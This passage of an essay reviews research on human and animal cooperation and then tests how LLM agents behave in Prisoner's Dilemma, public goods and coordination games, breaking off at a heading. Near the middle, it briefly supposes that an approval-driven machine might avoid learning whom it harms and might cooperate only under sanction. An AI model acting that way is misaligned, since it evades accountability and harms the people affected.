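The argument from unequal power is that people behave well largely because others can make them. Byrnes thinks much of the reason is inborn. Suppose a woman leaves her bag on a station bench and finds it there an hour later. If passers-by left it alone because of an inborn feeling for the owner, an engineer who wants an honest machine has to copy part of a human mind. If their parents taught them not to take things, the engineer has to copy an upbringing. If they were worried about the camera above the bench, even a machine with a perfectly human mind might steal the bag wherever there was no camera, so the engineer would have to build something like a society around the machine.

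These explanations can all be partly true, so the useful question is how much cooperation remains when researchers take one of the supports away.

### Five ways cooperation can evolve

An inborn tendency to help others is puzzling because the helper gives something up. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) describes a cooperator as someone who gives up some reproductive success (the cost, *c*) so that someone else gains some (the benefit, *b*). A defector gives up nothing but still receives help from cooperators. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors always do better and cooperators eventually die out, even though a population made up entirely of cooperators would do best.

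Nowak lists five mechanisms that can prevent natural selection from eliminating cooperation. In kin selection, people help relatives, who may carry the same genes. In direct reciprocity, they help someone who may later help them. In indirect reciprocity, people with a reputation for helping get more help from others. In network reciprocity, cooperators form clusters and mostly deal with one another. In group selection, groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often than groups of defectors. The table gives the condition for each mechanism, with a worked example for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

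| Mechanism | Condition | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b, where r is the chance of sharing a gene by descent | r must be above 1/3, so brothers (1/2) qualify and cousins (1/8) don't |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b, where w is the chance of meeting again | w must be above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | q must be above 1/3 |
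| Network reciprocity | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours each |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups | n must be less than twice m |

Direct reciprocity depends on *w*, the chance after each round that the two players meet again. Two players who use tit-for-tat each gain 2 points per round, a benefit of 3 minus a cost of 1. They can expect to play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, so each earns 2/(1 − *w*) in total. A player who always defects gains 3 points against a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore scores higher if 2/(1 − *w*) is more than 3, so *w* must be above one third. If *w* is one half, for example, the cooperator expects 4 points and the defector 3. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier had the same threshold because its benefit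 was also three times its cost.

Cooperation is harder to start than to maintain. A large population of tit-for-tat players can resist a few defectors if *w* is at least one third. But for a single tit-for-tat player's descendants to take over a population of defectors more often than they would by chance, *w* must be above three fifths. Even between tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection sets off a long series of reprisals. A more forgiving version, which ignores a defection with probability 1 − c/b (two times in three in this example), handles such mistakes better.

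These rules come from simplified models, and some depend on the models' details. The rule for networks, for instance, depends on how individuals replace one another. According to *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion*, cooperation gets no advantage under the birth-death rule, a standard way of modelling replacement.

Nowak's rules can't settle whether human cooperation is inborn, because reproduction in them can be genetic or cultural. A habit of returning favours could spread because people who had it left more children, or because other people copied it. *Human cooperation* (2013), a review he co-wrote, defines each mechanism as an interaction structure, meaning the way individuals meet and compete. A machine could acquire habits that evolved within such a structure and then work where the structure is missing. For example, if an agent deals with a million strangers once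 each, under a new name every time, then *w* (the chance of meeting again) and *q* (the chance of knowing someone's reputation) are both close to zero.

### Infants who pick things up

Very young children are a good place to look for inborn cooperation because they have had little time to learn it. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months. They used ten tasks in which a man the infants had just met ran into a small problem. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his hands full of magazines. Each task also had a control version in which he did much the same thing without needing help, such as throwing the marker on the floor on purpose. Each child saw five tasks with the problem and the other five in the control version.

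In six of the ten tasks, the infants performed the helpful action significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he did not. All but two infants helped at least once. They usually helped within seconds, and 84% of the helpful acts came before he had looked at the child or mentioned the problem. He never rewarded or praised them.

Other researchers have repeated the out-of-reach task with similar results. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review, reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help in this way, though how often varies, so the behaviour is unlikely to be a purely local custom. Infants could still have learned it, since by 18 months a child has spent more than a year among people who hand her things and smile when she hands them back. Warneken and Tomasello argue that infants this young have had little verbal encouragement to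 help, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them. The evidence supports a strong early readiness to help, but doesn't establish that helping is inborn.

Toddlers also give up almost nothing by picking up a marker, whereas a social dilemma requires a sacrifice. In a later experiment, *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, infants made a larger sacrifice by giving an adult desirable food even when they had reason to want it themselves. A table stood between them and the adult, and they could have carried the food off to their parent instead.

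### Do chimpanzees care?

Chimpanzees are one of our two closest living relatives, so a trait they share with people probably has old biological roots. One found only in people might depend on something more recent, such as language or culture.

In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) tested whether 18 chimpanzees at two research centres would give food to another chimpanzee when they lost nothing by it. Each animal could pull one of two handles. Both delivered the same food to the chimpanzee that pulled, but one also delivered food to a familiar chimpanzee in the next enclosure. As a control, the animals made the same choice with the next enclosure empty.

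At the centre in Louisiana, the seven chimpanzees picked the generous option 58% of the time with a partner present and 56% of the time alone. The eleven in Texas picked it 48% of the time in both conditions. No individual was significantly more generous with a partner present. Their choices depended more on whether the generous option was on the left or the right than on whether they had a partner. When only one option gave them food, they chose it more than nine times in ten, so they were paying attention to their own rewards. *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities* (Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up with two populations, reported another negative result.

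Joseph Henrich, a researcher on Silk's team, took the first result as a sign of a deep difference between humans and chimpanzees. In a press release from Emory University (2005), he said that chimpanzees become selfish again when kinship and reciprocity are removed, and that people can care about strangers because culture and genes evolved together.

But chimpanzees do better when somebody visibly needs help. Warneken and Tomasello gave versions of their tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees. All three fetched objects that their caretaker was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with other kinds of problem. This is weak evidence, because there were only three animals, they saw the caretaker every day, and people had rewarded them in the past for handing things over.

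In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a person they barely knew, alongside 36 infants. When the person was reaching for an object, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants handed it over at least once. Offering a reward made no difference to either species. In another experiment, nine chimpanzees could release a chain holding shut a door that another chimpanzee was trying to get through to reach food. By the last two trials, they released it 89% of the time, compared with 39% when the other chimpanzee was trying to reach food behind a different door.

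Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suspected that chimpanzees simply liked playing with the equipment. They gave 13 chimpanzees a peg to pull out. For six of them, this unlocked a box of food for a partner, and for the other seven it locked the box. At first the two groups pulled the peg 83% and 86% of the time, respectively, but both soon lost interest. The researchers then taught them how the box worked by letting them get food from it themselves. Those that passed the training showed that they understood the peg when the food was for them, but the two groups still behaved alike when a partner was at the box.

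Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, suggested that the chimpanzees might not have understood the task. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, accepted this possibility for the first experiment but not for the second, which followed the training. The reply is reasonable, but curiosity about a peg can't easily explain why chimpanzees in the earlier study released the chain more often when doing so was useful.

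A larger experiment suggests that part of the disagreement may come from testing different groups. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) put a button in the outdoor enclosures of three groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Pushing it released juice from a fountain too far away for the pusher to drink from at the same time. The 29 chimpanzees that regularly used the button pushed it more as the weeks went by, and less when no chimpanzee could reach the juice. After about a third of the pushes, the animal headed for the fountain, so some of them may have hoped for a drink. A push benefited more animals in the two groups whose members fed peacefully side by side than in the third, where there was more aggression and the chimpanzees favoured their families more.

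So chimpanzees probably have some tendency to help, but researchers still dispute its motive, and it seems to depend on who they are with. Infants help in more kinds of situation and need less prompting. Henrich's sharp contrast between the species now looks too simple, although nobody has shown chimpanzees giving up food they want, as the infants did.

### Paying to punish a stranger

Adults face harder temptations than toddlers. People typically contribute 40–60% of their money in the early rounds of a public goods game and less as the game goes on, according to the summary of earlier work in Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*.

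In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play in groups of four to test what happens when players can punish one another. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed to a shared pool returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a player earned 12 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them.

The students played six rounds like this and six in which they could also pay one token to take three from another player. If the other three members of a group spend five tokens between them on punishing a free-rider, he loses 15 and would have done better to contribute. But each of them would rather somebody else paid. Fehr and Gächter also changed the groups every round. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher couldn't benefit if the free-rider behaved better later.

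Even so, about 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and they mostly punished people who had contributed less than average. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the players contributed at least 15 tokens. In the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer.

Both sides can cite this result. Cooperation collapsed among ordinary students when nobody could enforce it, so good intentions weren't enough. But when enforcement was possible, the students did it themselves, paying to punish people they would never meet again. They said that free-riders would make them angry, and such anger may well have an inborn basis. The computer simulation in *When Punishment Pays* shows one way a tendency to punish could have evolved. When defectors responded to punishment by cooperating, both cooperation and punishment, initially absent, spread until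 about 94% of the population cooperated and half punished.

Many laboratories have since found that punishment raises contributions, but it doesn't do so everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 places, but kept the groups together for ten rounds. With punishment available, players in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average and players in Athens about 6. In some places, players often punished others for contributing more than they did themselves, perhaps in revenge. This was more common where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. The rules and payoffs were the same in every city, so the difference had to come from the players themselves or what they expected of one another.

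### Games in fifteen societies

Students in cities still have much in common. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from similar games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The main test was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

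No society behaved like that, but the societies differed from one another far more than groups of students do. The average offer among university students is usually a bit over 40%. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon it was 26%, and people almost never refused an offer. Among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who have to share out a large catch after every successful hunt, it was more than half. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person under an obligation.

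Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. Players' age, sex and wealth explained little. Some players also linked the games to familiar customs. The Orma of Kenya compared a public goods game to *harambee*, a local practice of collecting money for projects such as a school. This is similar to Leibo and colleagues' theory that people decide what to do by asking what kind of situation they are in.

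The samples were small, with only ten pairs of players in some societies, and the researchers' methods differed from site to site. Henrich and colleagues ran a second round of games in fifteen populations with more uniform methods, and in 2010 they reported that markets were again linked to fairer offers. This correlation can't show that markets make people fair, because fair-minded people may find it easier to trade. But genetic differences are unlikely to explain a pattern that follows how people earn their living, so upbringing and custom must account for much of it.

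### The option not to know

In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject a mean offer and leave the proposer with nothing, so proposers may be generous out of prudence. A dictator game removes that threat because the recipient cannot reject the offer. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a dictator game to test whether people who share do so because they want a fair result.

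In the basic version, the dictator could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. Of 19 dictators, 14 chose the equal split.

In the second version, the dictator still chose between $6 and $5 for himself, but he didn't know what each option would pay the other player. Half the time the payoffs were the same as in the basic version. The other half, the $6 option was better for the other player too. He could find out which payoffs applied by clicking a button, which cost nothing. Someone who wanted to be fair would click it, but 14 of the 32 dictators didn't. Of the 16 whose payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only 6 chose the equal split.

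Those are small numbers, but the result has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 22 papers with more than 6,500 participants. People avoided the information about 40% of the time, and the chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by roughly 16 percentage points.

Many people seem to share because they would feel or look bad if they knowingly took more, and are relieved to have an excuse. The dictators were anonymous, so much of the pressure must have come from their own opinion of themselves. Others were generous even when they had an excuse. The students therefore had quite different motives, though they would have looked equally kind in the basic game.

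### What would have to be copied

The infant studies give the best support to researchers who want to copy the brain, because they suggest that something in human development produces helpfulness early and in very different countries. If chimpanzees share part of it, scientists could study some of the mechanism in other animals, which would make Byrnes's programme more practical. But the large differences between adult societies, such as Lamalera and the Machiguenga villages, suggest that a machine with human drives would also need an upbringing, and its makers would have to choose what kind of society to model that upbringing on.

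The behaviour of Dana's dictators also suggests a risk in copying Approval Reward, the drive that Byrnes thinks makes people want others to think well of them. If this drive is what keeps people fair, a machine that has it might learn to avoid finding out whom it harms. An engineer would do better to copy the people who clicked the button, but nobody knows what makes them different.

The cross-cultural games support the view that machines can learn cooperation from human data, since so much of what people count as fair is plainly learned. They also show that what a machine learns would depend heavily on whose data it is given. But learning what people count as fair may not be enough to make a machine cooperate. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew what a good group member would do, and most of them stopped doing it when there was no punishment. A language model that has absorbed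 their habits may also need sanctions, but a fine would not deter an agent that has no use for the tokens it would lose.

The evidence bears less directly on the proposal by Dupoux and colleagues that machines should learn as animals do. None of these experiments followed a child from her first months to see how helping develops, so they can't show whether she learned it through her own actions, by watching others, or hardly at all. The findings on Zambian chimpanzees suggest that an animal's companions affect how generous it becomes. If the same is true of machines that learn throughout their lives, a well-behaved machine could start to behave worse when its companions behave badly.

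Sceptics can point to the collapse of cooperation without punishment and to the dictator-game players who preferred not to know how their choices affected the other person. These are small, safe versions of the situation sceptics worry about, in which nobody can hold the agent to account. But nobody could hold players to account in the basic dictator game either, and 14 out of 19 still gave up a dollar for a stranger who had no power over them. A dollar is a much smaller stake than the power sceptics have in mind. An engineer who takes both results seriously would want to reproduce the motive to help others, keep the institutions that support cooperation, and make it hard for the machine to avoid learning how its actions affect people.

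## Do artificial agents cooperate as people do in experimental games?

If language models have learned to cooperate from human writing, they should behave much like people in the games economists use to study human behaviour. For example, they should differ from one another as human players do, and free-ride more as a public goods game goes on. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same rules as human players and comparing their choices.

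### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid

One of the most direct comparisons is *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which put LLM agents through the protocol of an earlier experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In the simplest network, a grid with 625 places, each player had four neighbours. Each round, a player made one choice, to cooperate or defect, that applied to all four. If two neighbours both cooperated, they got 7 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector got 10 points and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything.

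Suppose three of Ana's neighbours cooperate and the fourth defects. If Ana cooperates, she earns 3 × 7 + 0 = 21 points. If she defects, she earns 3 × 10 + 0 = 30. She gains 9 points by defecting, but her neighbours lose 31 in total, because each of the three cooperators loses 7 and the defector loses the 10 he would have earned from her. With *n* cooperating neighbours, she earns 7*n* by cooperating and 10*n* by defecting, so she earns more by defecting unless all four neighbours defect, in which case she earns nothing either way.

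The agents received these rules as text, with the colours green and brown replacing "cooperate" and "defect" to make the game harder to recognise. After each round, the prompt listed the neighbours' choices and earnings. It included an instruction to each agent to maximise its own points, and described the neighbours as human, although they were other agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note that describing the neighbours as human affected the results substantially.

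The researchers first ran nine openly available models on the grid. The models cooperated at very different rates, so the researchers continued with a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose results were closest to the human ones. Choosing the model this way guaranteed a fairly good match with the human average, so the mismatches are more informative than the match.

On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and the model's agents in 29.1%. In both groups, cooperation fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Individual cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 0.170 compared with 0.069 for the agents. If the rates followed a bell curve, about two thirds of people would cooperate in 20% to 54% of rounds, and about two thirds of the agents in 22% to 36%.

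The researchers also tried an uneven network, in which players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, and versions of both networks that gave players new neighbours every round.

| Network | People: mean (spread) | Model: mean (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
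| Uneven, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

People cooperated at similar rates on both fixed networks, as did the model's agents, although theorists had expected an uneven network to encourage cooperation. The model came close to the human spread only on the fixed uneven network, perhaps partly because its agents were in more varied positions there.

As a baseline, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues considered a hypothetical population of identical agents that cooperate at random at the average human rate. On the fixed uneven network, and on the grid with changing neighbours, these random agents' individual cooperation rates were closer to people's than the model's were. The random agents had the advantage of being given the human average, but this is still a poor result for the model's agents, which could see what their neighbours had done.

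### Conditional cooperation

Many people in these games cooperate if others do, which researchers call conditional cooperation. To measure it on a network, they calculate how likely a player is to cooperate after a round in which none, a quarter, half or more of the neighbours cooperated. In the human experiment, this probability varied roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperated, with one line for players who had just cooperated and another for players who had just defected.

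The model's choices also depended on its neighbours, but by a different rule from people's. On the fixed grid, its probability of cooperating differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after it had cooperated and 22 points after it had defected. After defecting, it also responded to its neighbours in the opposite direction to people.

The mismatch may have arisen partly because some people in the original experiment played at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. The rises and falls in cooperation on the grid then followed the human ones more closely, and the 39-point error fell to 25 points. The model's rule still clearly differed from the human one, so random play can't be the whole explanation.

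A model can also have a humanlike rule for how much to give and still not play like a person. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and ten rounds. When the largest model was asked how much it would give at different average contributions by the others, its answers rose by about 0.5 tokens, and sometimes as much as 0.7, for each extra token in that average. People who cooperate conditionally increase their contributions by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens.

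This partial matching helps to explain why human contributions fall. If players match only part of what others give, the average drops, and in the next round they match part of a smaller amount. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest model could state a humanlike rule, but its contributions didn't fall as they do when people follow such a rule. Teo's study is a working draft about one family of fairly small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

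### More generous than people?

In an earlier review of fifteen comparisons, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) found that models mostly divided money more equally and cooperated more often than people. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Models did worse than people in Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to be in the same place but each prefers a different one.

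The review is stronger evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. Teo took most of the figures from abstracts, many of which gave no usable number, and some of the studies had no human players of their own. Most of the models are also old. A smaller, later test by Gao and Raffo (2026), *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found a difference in the same direction. Human cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% with changing partners, while most of the five models tested remained highly cooperative in both conditions.

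The pattern is less consistent when more models are compared. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The human rate was about 37%, near the middle of that range. The models were much more alike in coordination and competition games.

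These figures aren't strictly comparable. The human average comes from games played once, whereas the models mostly played ten rounds with the same partner, which gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. Affonso also tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the cheaper ones played one another as well. But tougher opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time right after its partner cooperated.

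Cooperation rates also changed sharply between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's Gemini Flash rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions. Affonso suspects that the developers' different post-training methods are responsible, but can't confirm this from outside the companies.

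Players have less reason to cooperate in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, then never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that it may simply not take the lack of retaliation into account when choosing.

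Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. This strategy could explain any cooperation in the final round without the model valuing cooperation, because a tit-for-tat player cooperates whenever its partner cooperated in the previous round.

### When reasoning and memory get in the way

Since about 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering. The extra reasoning might lead models to cooperate, because everyone does better if everyone contributes, or to free-ride, because an individual player can earn more that way.

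Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of model in a public goods game with seven agents and fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Only one group, the sanctioning group, let members punish or reward each other. The game multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among the members. Each agent in the sanctioning group also received 20 more tokens, each of which it could spend to take three tokens from another member or give another member one.

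| Players | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones. About 69% of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, while none of the ordinary models ever gave so little. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, which is the only difference between its three settings, so these results don't show that reasoning itself makes models selfish. The reasoning models also all came from OpenAI, so some of the gap may reflect how one company trained them.

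Longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each agent could see. Agents usually defected when they could see no history, and cooperated more when they could see a few rounds, because they could then return favours. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see eighty.

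In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of the length of the history. Liu and colleagues think the difference depends on what the agent takes from the past. When one agent defects and another retaliates, both moves remain in a long record for many rounds and can prompt further retaliation. People forget, which makes it easier to forgive. However, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which very long memories reduced human cooperation too.

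To test whether length alone caused the fall in cooperation, the researchers replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, and much of the cooperation returned. Cooperation also often fell less when the agents had to choose without first writing out their reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then trained one of the affected models on passages of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, although the passages came from only one game. But 98% of the passages ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate as much as to think ahead.

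### Paying when there is nothing to protect

An agent might cooperate without responding to its situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game modelled on the problem of preventing climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everybody keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability *p*.

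If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − *p*) units, where *p* is the risk. At a 90% risk that is 4 units, so the group does better by reaching the target. At a 10% risk it is 36, so a group that cares about its average payoff should contribute nothing. The two payoffs are equal at a 50% risk. Human groups in the original experiment responded to the risk, with half reaching the target at 90% and none at 10%.

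Four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. When there was no risk, and contributing protected nobody, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B still contributed roughly 20 units, and Grok 4.20 contributed 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna kept its money. Extreme caution could explain the contributions made under risk, since a disaster leaves a player with nothing, but it doesn't explain those made at zero risk.

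The prompt may have caused some of this behaviour. The agents were told that the group "must" reach the target but not what they were trying to achieve, so they could reasonably have taken the target as their task. Huynh and colleagues replaced "must" and other loaded words with neutral ones, but this changed little. When they also told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

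Even then, these two models contributed about 20 units at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted its contribution to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. When the researchers asked separately which strategy would earn more on average, all three models mostly answered correctly, but identifying the better strategy had little effect on how they played.

Habits like these can also make cooperation fail. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in 2% of games. They would have succeeded every time if each agent had repeated its previous move.

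### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflicting results come from testing different models, but even the same model can behave quite differently from one study to the next. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost everything in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game and cooperated consistently in several of Liu and colleagues' games. In Affonso's tests, however, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and, oddly, more often (22.2%) after its partner had defected.

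The rules and prompts probably account for much of this. Liu and colleagues told their agents to aim for long-term rewards and said that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. Affonso told agents that most games would end after ten rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal but let them join a group with punishments and rewards. Each of these differences could also change what a person would do.

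Studies also disagree about whether contributions decline. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in groups of ten. Contributions typically began at about 55% of an agent's wealth and then fell, as they do among people, whereas those of Teo's Qwen models held steady or rose. Hu and colleagues used larger models, which had to predict what the others would give before each decision. Making these predictions may have made the models more responsive when others gave less than expected. In the same study, contributions held up better when agents could see what each individual gave.

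The models' familiarity with the games, which Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation warned about, is harder to rule out. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with random letters, but a model may still recognise the game from its standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

Teo makes familiarity the basis of a theory, expressed in two equations:

y(human) = y(strategic) + δ

y(model) = y(strategic)

Here *y* is the choice a player makes, and *y*(strategic) is the choice that standard game theory recommends. δ is the human departure from that recommendation, which Teo attributes to limits on how much people can work out. According to the theory, a model can retrieve the textbook answer to a familiar game without working it out, so it doesn't depart from that answer as people do.

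This explanation fits games in which more capable models come closer than people to the theoretical solution, but it fits the Prisoner's Dilemma badly. The textbook answer to the one-shot version is to defect, yet in Teo's own review GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people. The model may have retrieved something else, such as the many passages that praise cooperation, or post-training may have taught it to be agreeable. Researchers can't easily tell these explanations apart without knowing what a model was trained on.

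### What a matching average can hide

Two groups of ten players could both cooperate 30% of the time in different ways. In the first, three players always cooperate and seven never do. In the second, all ten cooperate in three rounds out of ten. Removing the seven least cooperative players would raise cooperation to 100% in the first group but leave it at about 30% in the second. The narrow spread among the agents on the grid matters because the average alone doesn't show this difference. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a model may be good enough to forecast a group's average in familiar conditions, but not to predict what people would do if the rules changed.

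Llama-3.3-70B and people contributed similar amounts on average in the game with sanctions (18.7 and 18.3 tokens), but they used punishment very differently. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama's agents gave only 0.06. Without punishment, the human groups would probably contribute much less, as groups did in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Llama's contributions would probably change little, because they seem not to have depended on punishment.

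A rise in average contributions can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues added one or two programmed players that always gave everything, and this stopped or reversed the decline in the other agents' contributions. Afterwards, each agent played once with nine strangers, keeping only a short summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with these programmed players did not give significantly more than the others. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents had adapted to their groups without adopting a norm. People might well do the same, and the study had no human comparison group.

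These results don't show that a machine needs human drives to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano both learned from large amounts of text, yet they behave so differently that much must depend on their developers' choices. But a humanlike average is weak evidence that a machine cooperates for human reasons. Removing the risk, the punishment or the next round is a much better test, because a person's behaviour would usually change. A developer may not want a machine to match people exactly, since the people on the grid defected in most rounds.

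## Does cooperation carry over to new partners and situations?

In most of those experiments, each agent played with copies of itself. An agent in real use would have to deal with people and with agents that other companies trained, often in unfamiliar settings. Agents that cooperate almost perfectly with their own copies are often poor at zero-shot coordination, which means working with partners they haven't trained with.

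### Private conventions

Hanabi is a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, and help one another with a limited number of hints. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that had learned the game together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. A human partner would probably think the hint was about colour.

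Such codes come from self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Training rewards the pair for its score, so any code that both copies use will do, even if a new partner would not understand it.

Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go, but it works less well for teamwork. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small games. In both, the agent plans for the human to make the best move, but a human mistake hurts the agent only when they are partners. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points and gets only 1 if the human blunders.

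Researchers tested whether self-play agents, which train by playing with copies of themselves, could cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. One kitchen, Coordination Ring, is a loop. The cooks stay out of each other's way if they walk in the same direction, but meet head-on if they don't. For each part of the task, the self-play agents usually expected movement in one particular direction. When a person came the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave way. If a kitchen involved three such choices, each with two equally good options, two agents trained separately would agree on all three only one time in eight.

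Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained through self-play with an agent trained to work with a simple model of human play, which they built from recorded games. They paired each agent with a second simulated human that none had trained with. The self-play agents did far worse with this partner than with copies of themselves, and worse than the agent that had trained with a human model.

In tests with 60 real people, the agent trained on the human model did better than the best self-play agent in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two. The gap was smaller than in the simulation, probably because real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. A good score for a human-agent team may therefore come more from the person's flexibility than from the agent's.

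### Training with many partners

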